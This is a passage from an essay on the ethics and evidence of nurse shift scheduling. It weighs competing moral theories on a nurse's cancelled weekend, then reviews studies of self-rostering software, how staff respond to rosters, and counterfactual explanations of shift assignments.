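A person's claim is something other people owe her. Ruth's wish became a claim when the ward promised her the weekend, and she could release the ward from that promise if the wedding were called off. Her right to rest doesn't depend on a promise or a request, just as a hospital owes an unconscious patient a nurse even though she can't ask for one. Article 24 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to rest and leisure, including reasonable limits on working hours. The German care workers who never asked for a day off had this right as much as the colleague who asked 26 times. This is a reason to make minimum rest a hard constraint instead of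 a field on the request form.

### Adding up everyone's welfare

Utilitarians would choose the option that produces the most total welfare. To apply this to Ruth's weekend, suppose being one nurse short adds 1 in 20,000 to each patient's risk of dying, and each patient who dies loses five years of healthy life. Both numbers are invented. The studies of understaffing estimate averages over many patients and days, so they can't give the effect of one missing nurse on one Saturday.

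expected loss = 20 patients × 1/20,000 × 5 years ≈ 1.8 days of healthy life

That is about two hours per patient. The total favours letting Ruth go to the wedding if she would give up three days of healthy life to be there, but calling her in if she would give up only one. No manager knows the risk to within a factor of two on a Friday evening, and doubling it to 1 in 10,000 raises the patients' loss to about 3.7 days, which could reverse the answer.

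It isn't obvious why anyone should add up welfare. Harsanyi's best-known argument for doing so is mathematical. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains it with an example of dividing fruit between two people, which works equally well if they are dividing weekends.

Imagine two ways of tossing a coin for Anna's and Ruth's weekends. In the first, heads gives both nurses the weekend off and tails gives it to neither. In the second, heads gives it only to Anna and tails only to Ruth. Each nurse has a 50% chance either way, so both lotteries are equally good for each of them. Harsanyi assumes that they are therefore equally good overall. He also assumes that the value of a lottery is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the value of neither nurse being off is 0, then:

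½ × value of both off = ½ × value of only Anna off + ½ × value of only Ruth off

Doubling both sides shows that the value of both weekends is the sum of the values of each.

Someone who cares about equality can reject the first assumption. The first lottery could be better because it always treats the two nurses alike, whereas the second always leaves one at work while the other is away, even though their chances are the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also discuss an objection from the economist Amartya Sen, that the numbers being added needn't be amounts of well-being. If each extra unit of well-being counts for less than the one before, two people with five units each are better than one with ten and one with none, despite the equal totals. This view, called prioritarianism, gives extra weight to people who are badly off. On most wards that would favour the patients over Ruth.

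Adding up also requires someone to compare Ruth's loss with a patient's. Many economists have thought this meaningless, because nobody can look into another person's mind. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that we make such comparisons all the time, for example when we consider which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. These judgements can be wrong, especially about people whose backgrounds differ greatly from our own, but that doesn't make them meaningless.

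His method is to imagine being in each person's position with that person's own attitudes. Suppose you had an equal chance of being Ruth or any of the 20 patients. If Ruth stays at home, you have a 1 in 21,000 chance of being a patient who dies because of it. If she works, you have a 1 in 21 chance of being Ruth and missing the wedding. So calling her in is better if you would miss your own sister's wedding to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing five years of life. This makes the trade-off easier to picture, but thoughtful people could still answer differently.

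### Comparing complaints one at a time

The 1.8 days in this calculation is the total across all patients, who each lose about two hours on average. Only the total is large enough to weigh against a wedding. Critics of utilitarianism object that it treats separate people as if they were one large person.

Scanlon later developed an alternative called contractualism. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) explains that under this theory an act is permissible only if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. A natural way to apply the test is to compare individuals' complaints one by one and choose the option whose largest complaint is smallest.

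In Scanlon's most famous case, Jones is getting extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. We can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The annoyance of millions of viewers might add up to more than his pain, but it seems clear that we should help him, since no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

On the ward, Ruth is certain to miss the wedding if she works, while each patient faces an extra risk of 1 in 20,000 if she doesn't. Her complaint seems larger than any one patient's, so she should go. But by the same reasoning, she should go even if 2,000 patients faced that risk and the ward could expect 0.1 deaths. If hospitals made this choice on 1,000 Saturdays like Ruth's, they should expect about one patient to die, and that patient would have lost far more than any of the nurses had gained.

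Steuwer discusses a starker version from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. A government can stop a deadly pathogen in a way that makes Bob Johnson in Florida lose a leg, or in a way that exposes 40 million Californians to a dust cloud that will kill exactly one of them. Each Californian's risk is tiny, but it seems wrong to let someone die to save Bob's leg.

Steuwer's answer depends on why the victim is unknown. If one Californian already has a genetic condition that makes the dust fatal, that person can complain of certain death, even though nobody knows who it is. If a truly random process will determine the victim, each Californian can complain only of a tiny risk, and Steuwer would save Bob's leg. Otsuka would protect the Californians in both cases.

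This distinction is hard for a manager to use on a Friday evening because she doesn't know which of two situations her ward is in. A patient may already have a slow bleed that only a sixth nurse would notice, in which case her complaint has its full strength under Steuwer's theory. Or the danger may be that someone happens to fall while the nurses are busy, in which case each patient can complain only of a small risk.

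Other contractualists consider the complaint of whoever ends up worst off, reduced to reflect the chance that nobody is harmed. With the invented numbers, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that a patient dies, so this complaint is also worth about 1.8 days of healthy life. Ruth's case is then as close as it was when we added everyone's losses together. Scanlon didn't think he had solved the problem either, according to a later remark quoted in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024).

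### Putting patients' safety first

Many people would say that this arithmetic is inappropriate because patients' safety comes first, so Ruth should work. Patients can't check how many nurses are on duty, and most are too ill to go elsewhere if there are too few. They trust the hospital to protect them. Neither a death nor a missed sister's wedding can be made up for later, but the death is the greater loss.

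But judging by the figures from Griffiths and colleagues, adding a seventh nurse to a ward with six would probably make it slightly safer, as would adding an eighth. If any gain in safety outranks any nurse's weekend off, the ward should never let a rested nurse stay at home. A scheduler that puts staffing strictly first has the same problem unless there is a limit on the staffing level it aims for.

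People who put safety first may mean that patients should never have less than a decent minimum of care. If the minimum is five nurses, Ruth can go to the wedding as long as five others are on the shift, but she would have to work if there were only four. This view is much more plausible, and a hard constraint on coverage works the same way. But it makes the choice of minimum very important, because five nurses may be enough for 20 stable patients and too few if two of them are confused and need constant watching.

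Even someone who cared only about patient safety would have a reason to keep promises to nurses. If the ward cancels a nurse's weekend off to fill one gap in the schedule, she may leave, and her patients could have fewer nurses for months.

### The employer's right to decide

A hospital might answer that this is its decision, as long as it obeys the law and Ruth's contract. She agreed to work shifts her employer sets. The hospital pays the staff and is responsible for care on the ward, and somebody has to decide before Saturday morning. If every nurse could veto her own shifts, the ward might have nobody on duty at Christmas.

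This is a good argument for giving a manager the final word, but not a guide to how she should use it. She could have the authority to cancel Ruth's leave and still wrong Ruth by cancelling it for a petty reason. Ruth's agreement also carries less weight if there is only one hospital within driving distance. And if the contract makes approved leave binding, the hospital already used its right to decide when it approved the leave.

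The usual reply is that a hospital owes consideration to all its stakeholders, meaning everyone its decisions affect, whatever they have signed. The patients never agreed to a shift with five nurses. The hospital may also have caused the conflict by choosing not to pay for spare cover, which is a reason for it to bear the cost. Before calling Ruth, the manager should look for an agency nurse or offer a colleague extra pay to change her plans.

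The weakness of the stakeholder view is that it doesn't rank the stakeholders. A manager who has to consider everyone can defend almost any decision by pointing to whichever group benefits. She can call Ruth in for the patients' sake, let her go for the staff's sake, or refuse to pay for an agency nurse because the money could help other patients.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The ward could ask the groups to rank the options, then follow the result. Suppose the nurses want the shift filled without breaking the promise, the patients' representatives want a nurse who knows the ward, and the managers want to save money.

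| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | Agency nurse | One nurse short | Ruth works |
| Patients' representatives | Ruth works | Agency nurse | One nurse short |
| Managers | One nurse short | Ruth works | Agency nurse |

Whichever option the ward chooses, two of the three groups would prefer another. Two prefer an agency nurse to working one nurse short, two prefer working one nurse short to calling Ruth in, and two prefer calling Ruth in to an agency nurse.

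The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists four conditions that a procedure for combining people's rankings might be expected to meet:

- It works for any coherent set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
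- The group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no procedure that produces a consistent group ranking meets all four.

This doesn't rule out fair decisions on a ward or make all decisions equally good. With only two options, such as calling Ruth in or leaving her alone, majority voting meets all the conditions. With three or more, the ward can give up one of the conditions. Letting the manager's ranking always prevail gives up the third condition, and an employer with an unlimited right to decide would be what Arrow called a dictator.

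Most voting rules give up the fourth condition instead, and different rules can then pick different winners from the same votes. Whoever chooses the rule can therefore decide the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. The Borda rule, which the Pittsburgh food charity used, picks C. Ranked pairs, which resolves circular majorities by ignoring the narrowest one, picks B. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and then counts again, picks A.

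Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings, which don't show how much anyone stands to lose. The managers' dislike of paying for an agency nurse counts the same whether it would cost €300 or €3,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow thought comparisons of different people's welfare were meaningless. If Harsanyi is right that such comparisons are difficult but meaningful, the ward can use information that Arrow left out, and the theorem doesn't rule out adding up welfare.

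### Who counts as a stakeholder

Conitzer and colleagues write mainly about language models. Companies commonly train these models by asking people which of several answers they prefer, then rewarding the model for answers that those people would rate highly. When the people disagree, the training combines their judgements in ways that few of them could see or explain. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to use voting theory to choose deliberately how those judgements are combined.

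Before anyone can combine preferences, someone has to decide whose to collect. One proposal is to start with everyone the system will affect. If asking everyone is impractical, developers could pick a representative sample, let stakeholders elect representatives, or let each stakeholder delegate their say to someone they trust. Dedicated representatives would speak for those who can't easily state their preferences, such as small children and animals.

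Patients also need representatives because most of the people who will be in hospital in June don't know it in January, when a committee chooses the scheduler's weights. Former patients could speak for them, though not those who died or are still very ill. "Affected" is also a very broad test. The roster affects Ruth's sister, but few people would give her a vote on the ward's staffing.

Stakeholders needn't all have equal votes. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers might give more weight to experienced evaluators, and leave open whether the norms of democratic voting should apply to AI. An experienced nurse probably knows better than a patient how many nurses a shift needs, but she has no such advantage in judging how much a patient's safety should count against a colleague's weekend off.

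Some methods also reward exaggeration less than others. Suppose three committee members rate the seriousness of cancelling a promised weekend from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. If the committee uses the average, the first member can lower the result from 5 to 4 by answering 0 instead of 3. The median is 6 whichever answer he gives.

A scheduler can produce many almost identical rosters, which complicates any vote on them. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group want to eat at a Chinese restaurant and 48% at an Indian one. If the two floors of the Chinese restaurant are listed as separate options, its supporters split evenly between them and the Indian restaurant wins with the most first-choice votes. Adding near-copies of an option can also change the result under the Borda rule. A hospital that let its staff vote on rosters would need a rule that near-copies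 don't affect, or whoever drew up the list could influence the winner.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later work, reports that some methods of training models on human feedback provably violate desirable properties of this kind. It describes alignment as partly a matter of finding fair principles for including people's different values. A better way of combining votes wouldn't help June's patients if nobody had represented them.

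### Agreeing on a procedure

Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, notes that reasonable people disagree about such principles. Some give more priority to the worst off, and some are more willing to add up small benefits. Several countries set up national commissions to write principles for rationing health care, but critics found the results too general and unclear to use. Daniels, who developed his approach with James Sabin, thinks it is easier to agree on a fair way of deciding than on principles.

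*The four conditions of 'accountability for reasonableness'*, a table from a study of Ontario hospitals, sets out what such a procedure requires. The conditions were meant for decisions such as which treatments to fund, but they can also apply to Ruth's weekend.

| Condition | What it requires | On Ruth's ward |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Decisions and the reasons for them are public | Staff know in advance when the ward may cancel promised leave, and why |
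| Relevance | Fair-minded people can agree that the reasons are relevant | "Two patients need constant watching" is a relevant reason, but "Ruth never complains" isn't |
| Appeals and revision | People can challenge a decision and get it changed | On Friday evening, Ruth can reach someone who has the power to reverse it |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the process meets the other conditions | Someone outside the ward checks how it handles such cases |

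Ruth could accept a decision made this way even if she disagreed with it, because she would know the reasons and could respond to them. The ward would also learn from each case. If the ward cancelled Ruth's leave because it had two confused patients, the next nurse could ask whether her own ward had patients like that.

Who takes part still matters. Daniels discusses a study of two committees deciding on new medical technologies, in which a single lay member on one was less effective than three on the other. The fairness committee at the Taiwanese hospital had one elected nurse among its 13 members.

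The main objection is that a fair procedure can produce a bad result. A criminal trial can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. A ward could likewise publish its reasons, hear every appeal and still keep cancelling the same nurse's weekends, because each time her colleagues' reasons seemed slightly better. The relevance condition doesn't prevent this, since patients' safety and a promise to a nurse are both relevant reasons and the condition doesn't rank them. Two wards could both follow the procedure and reach opposite decisions about whether Ruth goes to the wedding or is called in to work.

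A hospital can reduce the danger by setting limits that the procedure cannot override. No committee should be able to remove requirements for minimum rest or minimum staffing, or decide that nurses without children always work at Christmas. Ruth's case falls within those limits, so the manager still has to choose.

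## How staff respond to rosters made by software

The roster a hospital publishes isn't always the one its nurses work. A nurse whose manager calls her in on Saturday might work the shift, persuade a colleague to take it, call in sick or start looking for another job. Staff can respond in the same ways when software makes the roster.

### What nurses expect

Gerlach and colleagues asked nurses about AI scheduling before any of them had used it. They seem to have drawn on the same four Swiss focus groups as Renggli and colleagues, with 21 or 22 participants (the article gives both figures). Nurse leaders mainly hoped it would save time, while nurses hoped it would divide shifts more fairly and transparently. One nurse liked the idea of decisions that "don't feel personal anymore", because this would take the pressure off whoever had to make them.

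Other participants worried, too, that the software was impersonal. A home care nurse said, "A computer can't feel how someone's really doing." Nurses and leaders agreed that a person should have the final say.

If a manager can change the roster because she sees that one nurse is exhausted, the others can suspect her of favouritism again, but if she can't, the exhausted nurse has to work the shift. Gerlach and colleagues add that a scheduler can apply an unfair rule neutrally. Letting one nurse work only Mondays and Tuesdays might be fair or unfair, depending on how it affects everyone else.

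*Scheduling Is Everything* (Stimpfel, Leep-Lazar and colleagues, 2025) reports how ten staff nurses and six nurse managers at one American medical centre described their existing rosters. One nurse said that whoever makes the schedule reads it down the columns to check that every shift has enough staff, not along the rows to see each nurse's month. Another wanted her three 12-hour shifts spread over the week but often got them in a row, while colleagues who wanted three in a row sometimes didn't get them. Swapping some of these shifts might have helped everyone without any disadvantage to the ward. An AI scheduler could easily find such swaps, but only if the request form lets nurses say how they want their days spaced.

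The nurses accepted that they wouldn't get everything they asked for. One was content because she usually got at least 85% of the days she offered to work. Another praised a unit where, about 90% of the time, nurses got every day off that they had marked as unavailable. But one said she would never accept a job at a hospital where staff are simply told when they are working.

### When Finnish nurses enter their own shifts

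The largest studies of what staff do once a system is running come from Finland. They cover what researchers call participatory scheduling, in which nurses enter the shifts they want into a shared plan that shows how many people each shift needs and who else has picked it. Each ward sets its own rules, such as a minimum number of nights or who chooses first, and the head nurse approves the result. On the comparison wards, the head nurse drafts the roster and the nurses can only make requests.

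Karhula, Turunen and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of using participatory working time scheduling software*, followed 283 hospital employees who used such software and 394 who didn't, from 2015 to 2017. Users had about three times the odds of gaining control over their shifts that non-users had. They were also less likely to feel very sleepy around evening shifts, but they increasingly worked shifts of 12 hours or more. The researchers found no clear change in the other measures of wellbeing.

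*The Effect of Using Participatory Working Time Scheduling Software on Employee Well-Being* (Shiri, Karhula and colleagues, 2021) found similar results among 2,025 employees. After two years, users were about a third as likely as non-users to say they had little control over their shifts, and 30% less likely to sleep six hours or less. But they had just as much psychological distress and conflict between work and private life, and they rated their health no better. The two studies overlap in authors and years, so the second is only partly independent. Users and non-users in the second study also differed in how much control they had at the start, even after the researchers adjusted for it.

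The findings on sickness absence conflict. Turunen, Karhula and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of using participatory working time scheduling software on sickness absence*, studied about 9,000 employees on 121 wards that adopted the software and 117 that didn't. They compared the change in absence between the two groups, which removes any constant difference between them. On the wards that adopted the software, spells of absence fell by 6% relative to the other wards, and days lost to absences of one to three days fell by 7%, or about a quarter of a day per employee per year.

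Two years later, the same team got the opposite result. In *The Time-Varying Effect of Participatory Shift Scheduling on Working Hour Characteristics*, Turunen, Karhula and colleagues (2022) followed 16,488 people, 6,143 of whom started using the software. Short absences rose by 6% in the second year and 22% in the third. The third-year figure comes only from the people who started in 2017, so it is less certain than the sample size suggests. Users also worked more weekends and slightly more weeks of over 48 hours.

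Both results could be correct. The first study measured averages for whole wards, while the second included only people who stayed in shift work for all five years. Suppose a ward has 20 nurses who each take four days of short sick leave a year. After the ward introduces the software, each of them takes 4.5 days, but five new nurses join who take only one day each. The 25 nurses now take 95 days in total, or 3.8 each, so the ward's average has fallen even though each of the original nurses takes more sick days. Turunen and colleagues mention this kind of staff turnover as a possible reason, but they haven't shown that it happened.

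They also suspect that some nurses choose rosters that wear them out, for example by packing their shifts together to get a longer break. This is plausible, but the 2022 analysis already adjusted for long weeks, weekend work and short rests, so these can't easily account for the rise in absence. Nurses who also used a tool that checks a roster for tiring patterns had a smaller increase in absence, 15% in the third year. But they chose to use the tool, so they may already have been more careful about their health.

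According to the University of Jyväskylä's *The harmful aspects of shift work can be prevented through shift planning* (2025), Turunen's doctoral dissertation concludes that letting staff choose their shifts reduces absence in teams, but that individuals may plan shifts that make them ill over time. He also studied a Finnish law that has guaranteed 11 hours' rest between irregular shifts since 2020. Sickness absence fell by 13% in units that had to change their rosters, compared with units that didn't. Limiting which shifts nurses could choose may therefore have improved nurses' health more than letting them choose did.

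### The Danish trials of self-rostering

Fourteen Danish workplaces introduced software that let staff enter their preferred hours and veto particular days, and another 14 served as a comparison. Most were psychiatric or hospital wards. Albertsen (2012), in *Workplace policies and practices to promote work schedule flexibility*, divides the 14 that introduced the software into three groups. Groups A and B wanted to attract and keep staff. Employees in group A could choose when their shifts started and ended, while those in group B chose from a limited number of fixed shifts. Group C wanted to match staffing more closely to demand.

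The table shows the share of employees who gave each answer before the change and a year later.

| Group | Often or always influence their hours | Satisfied with their hours | Work takes energy from private life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: free choice of hours | 40% → 70% | 49% → 75% | 43% → 35% |
| B: choice of fixed shifts | 40% → 66% | 53% → 66% | 53% → 30% |
| C: flexibility for the employer | 53% → 45% | 67% → 50% | 26% → 34% |
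| Comparison | 39% → 43% | 60% → 65% | 45% → 44% |

Staff in group C had less influence after they got self-rostering software than before. *Work-life balance among shift workers* (Albertsen, Garde and colleagues, 2014) reports that these staff also had more conflict between work and family and spent less time with their children. The researchers conclude that the employer's reason for introducing the software was crucial. *Self-rostering in shift-work*, another article on the project, also attributes the differences between workplaces more to how they introduced the software than to what it could do.

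The case against group C is weaker than it looks in the table. The workplaces chose their own groups, and group C seems to have been a single workplace, so anything else that went wrong there during the year would look like an effect of the software. Its staff were also the most satisfied at the start, so they had the most room to become less satisfied.

In two trials, giving staff more choice over their hours didn't lead to better health. In *Implementation of self-rostering (the PRIO-project)* (2012), influence over hours rose most in group A, but physical symptoms, mental distress and sleep improved in group B. Group A's hours also became more irregular. Over four weeks, the share of its staff who worked at least one shift of nine hours or more rose from 39% to 71%, and the share who worked at least one of four hours or less rose from 8% to 27%. In a smaller eldercare trial, *The effect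 of work-time influence on health and well-being*, the staff who gained influence over their hours included 35 employees who scheduled themselves by computer, but the trial found no sign that this influence made staff healthier.

Only one of the Danish trials assigned teams at random, and it involved no scheduling software. *Evaluation of an open-rota system in a Danish psychiatric hospital* (Pryce, Albertsen and Nielsen, 2006) studied eight teams, four of which could design a new way of making rosters. Three chose an open rota, where staff write their preferred shifts into an empty plan and one or two colleagues then adjust it. After 20 months, these staff were more satisfied with their hours and swapped shifts less often than the control group, though their health was no better. The fourth team dropped out because it was too busy, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. Excluding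 it undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because the remaining teams may have had an easier workload.

Some of the Danish staff competed to enter their shifts first, so an open rota can favour whoever is quickest. The Finnish wards could prevent this with a rule about who chooses first. Their nurses still had to spend time choosing shifts, and after a year they were logging in about ten times for each three-week roster.

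### Software that assigns the shifts

These trials can't show how nurses respond when a program decides for them, as most of the schedulers described so far do. The evidence on that is much weaker. Nurses' satisfaction rose at the Taiwanese hospital after it introduced its scheduler, but there was no comparison group. The protests at HCA show that some nurses object, but not how many.

*Stabilizing work schedules in a call centre* (Olivella and Pastor, 2006) gives the clearest account of what staff did, as opposed to what they said. It describes a Spanish electricity company's call centre where experienced workers used to choose their hours and never worked weekends, while new recruits filled the gaps. A new management team applied the same conditions to everyone. The software gave each worker a fairly stable timetable, with at least a month's notice of changes, and assigned weekends according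 to how long ago each person had last worked one.

The 13 supervisors approved. Average turnover fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, a smaller drop than the managers had hoped for. But average absence rose from 3.4% to 4.9%, although everyone had expected it to fall.

Olivella and Pastor call this a sharp increase, but their quarterly figures are less clear. Compared with the same quarter a year earlier, absence was higher in the first two quarters under the new system and lower in the next two. It had already reached 6.75% in the last quarter before the change. The experienced workers had lost their free weekends and might have stayed home more often in protest, but the article doesn't give absence by seniority. The article does show that supervisors' approval is a poor guide to how rostered staff will behave.

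### What happens after the roster comes out

Nurses can fix a bad roster themselves, and some fixes leave a record that the hospital can learn from. When two nurses swap shifts, presumably both prefer the result, so the scheduler either made a poor choice or lacked information. If the hospital keeps the published roster as well as the shifts people worked, it might notice that nurses keep trading away early shifts that follow late ones. If it keeps only the final version, the nurses' fixes will look like the scheduler's work. For example, if a nurse was refused Friday off and then found a colleague to take the shift, the record will look as if her request had been granted.

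The Danish open rota reduced swaps, but in Finland participatory scheduling did not change the share of shifts that nurses worked as planned. A roster with few swaps can still be a bad one, because a shift can be so unpopular that nobody will take it.

Sick calls can hide problems with a roster. One of the American nurses blamed frequent sick calls on the lack of flexibility where she worked, and another said that colleagues called in sick when they couldn't find anyone to swap with. The hospital's records would count these absences as illness. A scheduler that forecasts absence from such records might plan extra cover for the days when the ward refuses the most requests, without anyone noticing that the refusals helped cause the absences.

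A hospital could check whether nurses call in sick more often on days they had asked to have off, but finding that pattern wouldn't prove they were pretending. One nurse waited four months to see a doctor because she couldn't fit an appointment around her shifts, and someone in her position may well be ill on the day she asked to have off. Punishing nurses for calling in sick makes the record of sick calls even less useful. Another nurse described a handwritten notebook of who had called in sick, and believed that those nurses got the hardest work the next day. Fewer nurses might call in sick on such a unit, but the roster would be no better and some would be working while ill.

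Informal deals are often kinder and harder to see. A manager told Stimpfel and colleagues that her nurses would accept an odd schedule one month to help a colleague, and she would make sure they got what they wanted the next. The scheduler has no record of these favors. If it evens out bad shifts over several months, it may make up for a weekend a nurse worked even though her colleague has already returned the favor.

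Deals can also break the rules that protect patients and staff. One nurse suggested that two people on 12-hour shifts could agree to change over at 9 instead of 7. If the day nurse works from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. and starts at 7 a.m. the next day, she gets only 10 hours' rest, although the roster shows 12.

When a nurse appeals to the planner instead, the planner learns that something is wrong, but others may not unless the planner writes it down. On one American unit, the nurses who make the schedule mark every changed request in red so that everyone can see how often they have moved each person. They try to move no one more than twice. If a planner fixes a problem without recording it, the software may repeat it next month. Appeals also don't reveal the problems of nurses who don't complain, and the planner may give the bad shift to one of them.

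The last response is to leave. One nurse liked her colleagues and workplace, and said the schedule was the only thing that would make her go. A resignation is expensive enough to get a manager's attention, but it comes too late to help the nurse who resigned, and she may have had several reasons. Resignations can also raise the scheduler's average rating. Suppose 15 nurses on a ward rate their rosters 4 out of 5 and the other five rate theirs 2, for an average of 3.5. If those five leave, the average rises to 4 even though the rosters haven't improved.

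### Better shifts or a say in them

Staff might accept a roster because it gives them the shifts they want or because they had a say in making it. If they care only about the shifts, a program could satisfy them by granting enough requests, without involving them any further. But even an excellent roster might leave them dissatisfied if they also want a say in how it is made.

Evidence from the Finnish and Danish software can't show whether staff benefit from having a say or from getting shifts that suit them, because people who choose their own shifts usually get both. The Danish researchers found that changes in working hours couldn't explain the gains in health and recovery. This seems to favour having a say, but the gains could also come from better-suited shifts, since a nurse who swaps a Tuesday for a Thursday works the same hours and may be much happier with them. In the German online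 experiment, shift workers judged joint decisions slightly fairer than a system's, which is only weak evidence that having a say matters.

*Periodic self-rostering in shift work* (2012) provides the most direct evidence that the shifts matter to staff. It compared the preferences of 285 hospital, call-centre and police employees with 29,433 shifts they worked. Employees whose morning, evening and night shifts matched their preferences were more satisfied, but a match on long shifts or short rests had no clear link to satisfaction. Staff who reported conflicts over working hours, or who couldn't predict their free time, were less satisfied and more likely to want a fixed schedule. These are correlations, and people who are unhappy at work for other reasons may also report more conflict.

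Participants in the focus groups said that one Swiss hospital had tried self-scheduling, but that staff were no more satisfied because the unpopular shifts often still went to the same people. In Finland, having much more control over their shifts didn't reduce nurses' distress or the conflict between their work and private lives.

The evidence slightly favours the view that getting the right shifts matters more to staff than having a say in the roster, and having a say probably helps most when it leads to those shifts. This conclusion is weak because it depends largely on one correlational study and a second-hand report about one hospital. A better test would randomly assign wards to two groups, use the same scheduler and grant the same share of requests in both, but let nurses in only one group discuss the draft and choose among several equally good rosters.

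## How a nurse or a union can contest a roster

Swapping a shift or calling in sick changes who works that shift, but not the scheduler's rules. A nurse can also object formally to a single shift, to the rule that produced it, or to the hospital using the scheduler at all. What she can achieve depends on which of these she contests.

| Target | Example | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| One shift | "I asked for Sunday off and I'm working" | The nurse, by asking the planner, or through a union grievance or a court if a contract or law protects her |
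| A rule or weight | "Requests count for too little" | Usually a union or works council, because a nurse on her own can only ask |
| The use of the system | "The hospital shouldn't score us like this" | A union or works council, a regulator or a court |

A nurse may get one shift changed without changing the rule that assigned it. If the planner gives Ruth this Sunday off, the same rule can still deny a colleague a Sunday off next month. A union may win a better rule for next year, but Ruth will still have to work this Sunday unless the planner also changes her shift.

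### Explaining one shift

Ruth might first ask why she was given the shift. A common kind of explanation lists the factors that affected her score, such as fatigue, experience and recent overtime, with a number for each. Shia and colleagues gave nurses lists like this, but the lists explain the model that predicts how much work a nurse can take on, not the program that assigns the shifts.

An accurate list of the factors behind a nurse's score can still omit the reason she was given a shift. Suppose Anna and Ruth have the same experience, overtime and fatigue, and both ask for Sunday off, but the ward can spare only one of them. The scheduler gives Anna the day off, even though their lists are identical. If Anna had withdrawn her request, Ruth would have had Sunday off with the same score. Ruth is working because of Anna's request and the number of nurses the ward needs, neither of which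 is on Ruth's list.

A list of the factors behind a decision can mislead even when the decision doesn't depend on anyone else. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a defendant whom two models rate as high-risk, one mainly because of his prior convictions and the other mainly because of his age. In a test on lending, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) found that 22.2% of the people refused credit could not have changed their prediction, so any list of factors to work on would have misled them. Ruth could likewise cut her overtime for months and still lose the next Sunday to Anna.

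The alternative is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have to be different for the result to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of a bank that refused a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 but would have accepted her at £45,000. For Ruth, the question is "What would have to change for me to have Sunday off?" The scheduler can answer it by solving the roster again with her Sunday off as a hard constraint and comparing the two results.

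*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that explains a shift assignment by testing the alternative, using a small roster modelled on the Yamanashi system. A nurse called Howard wants to know why he isn't on the day shift on February 8. The program forces him onto that shift, solves the roster again and checks for new penalties. It finds that Yanni, who prefers days, would have to work that night, which adds 3 penalty points. A list of Howard's own characteristics could not have shown him this effect on a colleague.

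But the solver couldn't finish the search for Howard's question, so the program stopped it after five seconds and used the best roster it had found. Howard would still read that every possible roster with him on days breaks some preference, though the search hadn't proved this. According to a note, other rosters might break different preferences, so the choice of Yanni was arbitrary. Of 12 people who read the explanation, nine understood it at once, but five wanted more information.

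Howard also learns what Yanni asked for. The hospital could tell him only that a colleague would have to work a night they didn't want, though on a small ward he might guess who it was.

### How close Ruth came

Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck, in *Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR*, show that one extra run can also measure how much more a request would have had to count. Their result applies when the scheduler adds up points for what it grants and looks for the highest total:

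weight needed = current weight + (best total − best total with the request granted)

Suppose Ruth's request is worth 10 points. The best roster scores 100 without her request, and the best roster that includes it scores 94, counting her 10 points. Her request would have to be worth 10 + (100 − 94) = 16 points for the two rosters to tie.

At exactly 16 points, the two rosters tie and the scheduler could return either. Because such ties can occur, *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak explanation, where the desired result holds in at least one of the best solutions, from a strong one, where it holds in all of them. With whole-number weights, Ruth needs 17 points to be certain of her Sunday.

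She can't raise the weight herself, but she can see that she only just missed out, because the six-point gap is less than the value of one ordinary request. A gap of several hundred points would suggest that the ward badly needed her.

The gap can also be zero. If Anna's and Ruth's requests are worth 10 points each and either nurse could cover the shift, the scheduler picks one for reasons unrelated to either nurse. Korikov and colleagues leave ties out because "arbitrary details of the algorithm" make an unsatisfying explanation. But ties could be common on a ward where every request has the same weight, and Ruth should be told if she lost by chance.

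Finding the smallest change to several rules at once is much harder. Engelhardt and colleagues needed up to a few hours for problems with at most 40 items, and a ward's roster is far larger. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) reports a much faster method, tested on choosing items for a knapsack and sites for facilities but not on rosters. Answering Ruth's narrower question takes only one more run of the scheduler. The Taiwanese scheduler takes about 13 minutes to make a monthly roster, so a hospital could probably answer her the same day.

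An answer is most useful to a nurse if she can act on it. In a timetabling example from *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations* (2022), a course can move to Friday if another moves from Monday to Tuesday. Similarly, a nurse might learn that she can have Sunday off if she works Saturday night. Once the roster is out, however, her colleagues have made plans too, so the program should keep most of their shifts fixed when it looks for a remedy. It may find that Sunday off was possible when the planner drew up the roster but isn't any more.

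Hospitals also have to show explanations to the people whose shifts are affected. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* describes a prototype that gives short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing". These help the planner, but a nurse can't learn from them why the program picked her rather than a colleague on the same shift.

### Bargaining over the rules

Even a perfect explanation only tells Ruth how the hospital's rules applied to her. To change the rules, nurses usually need a union.

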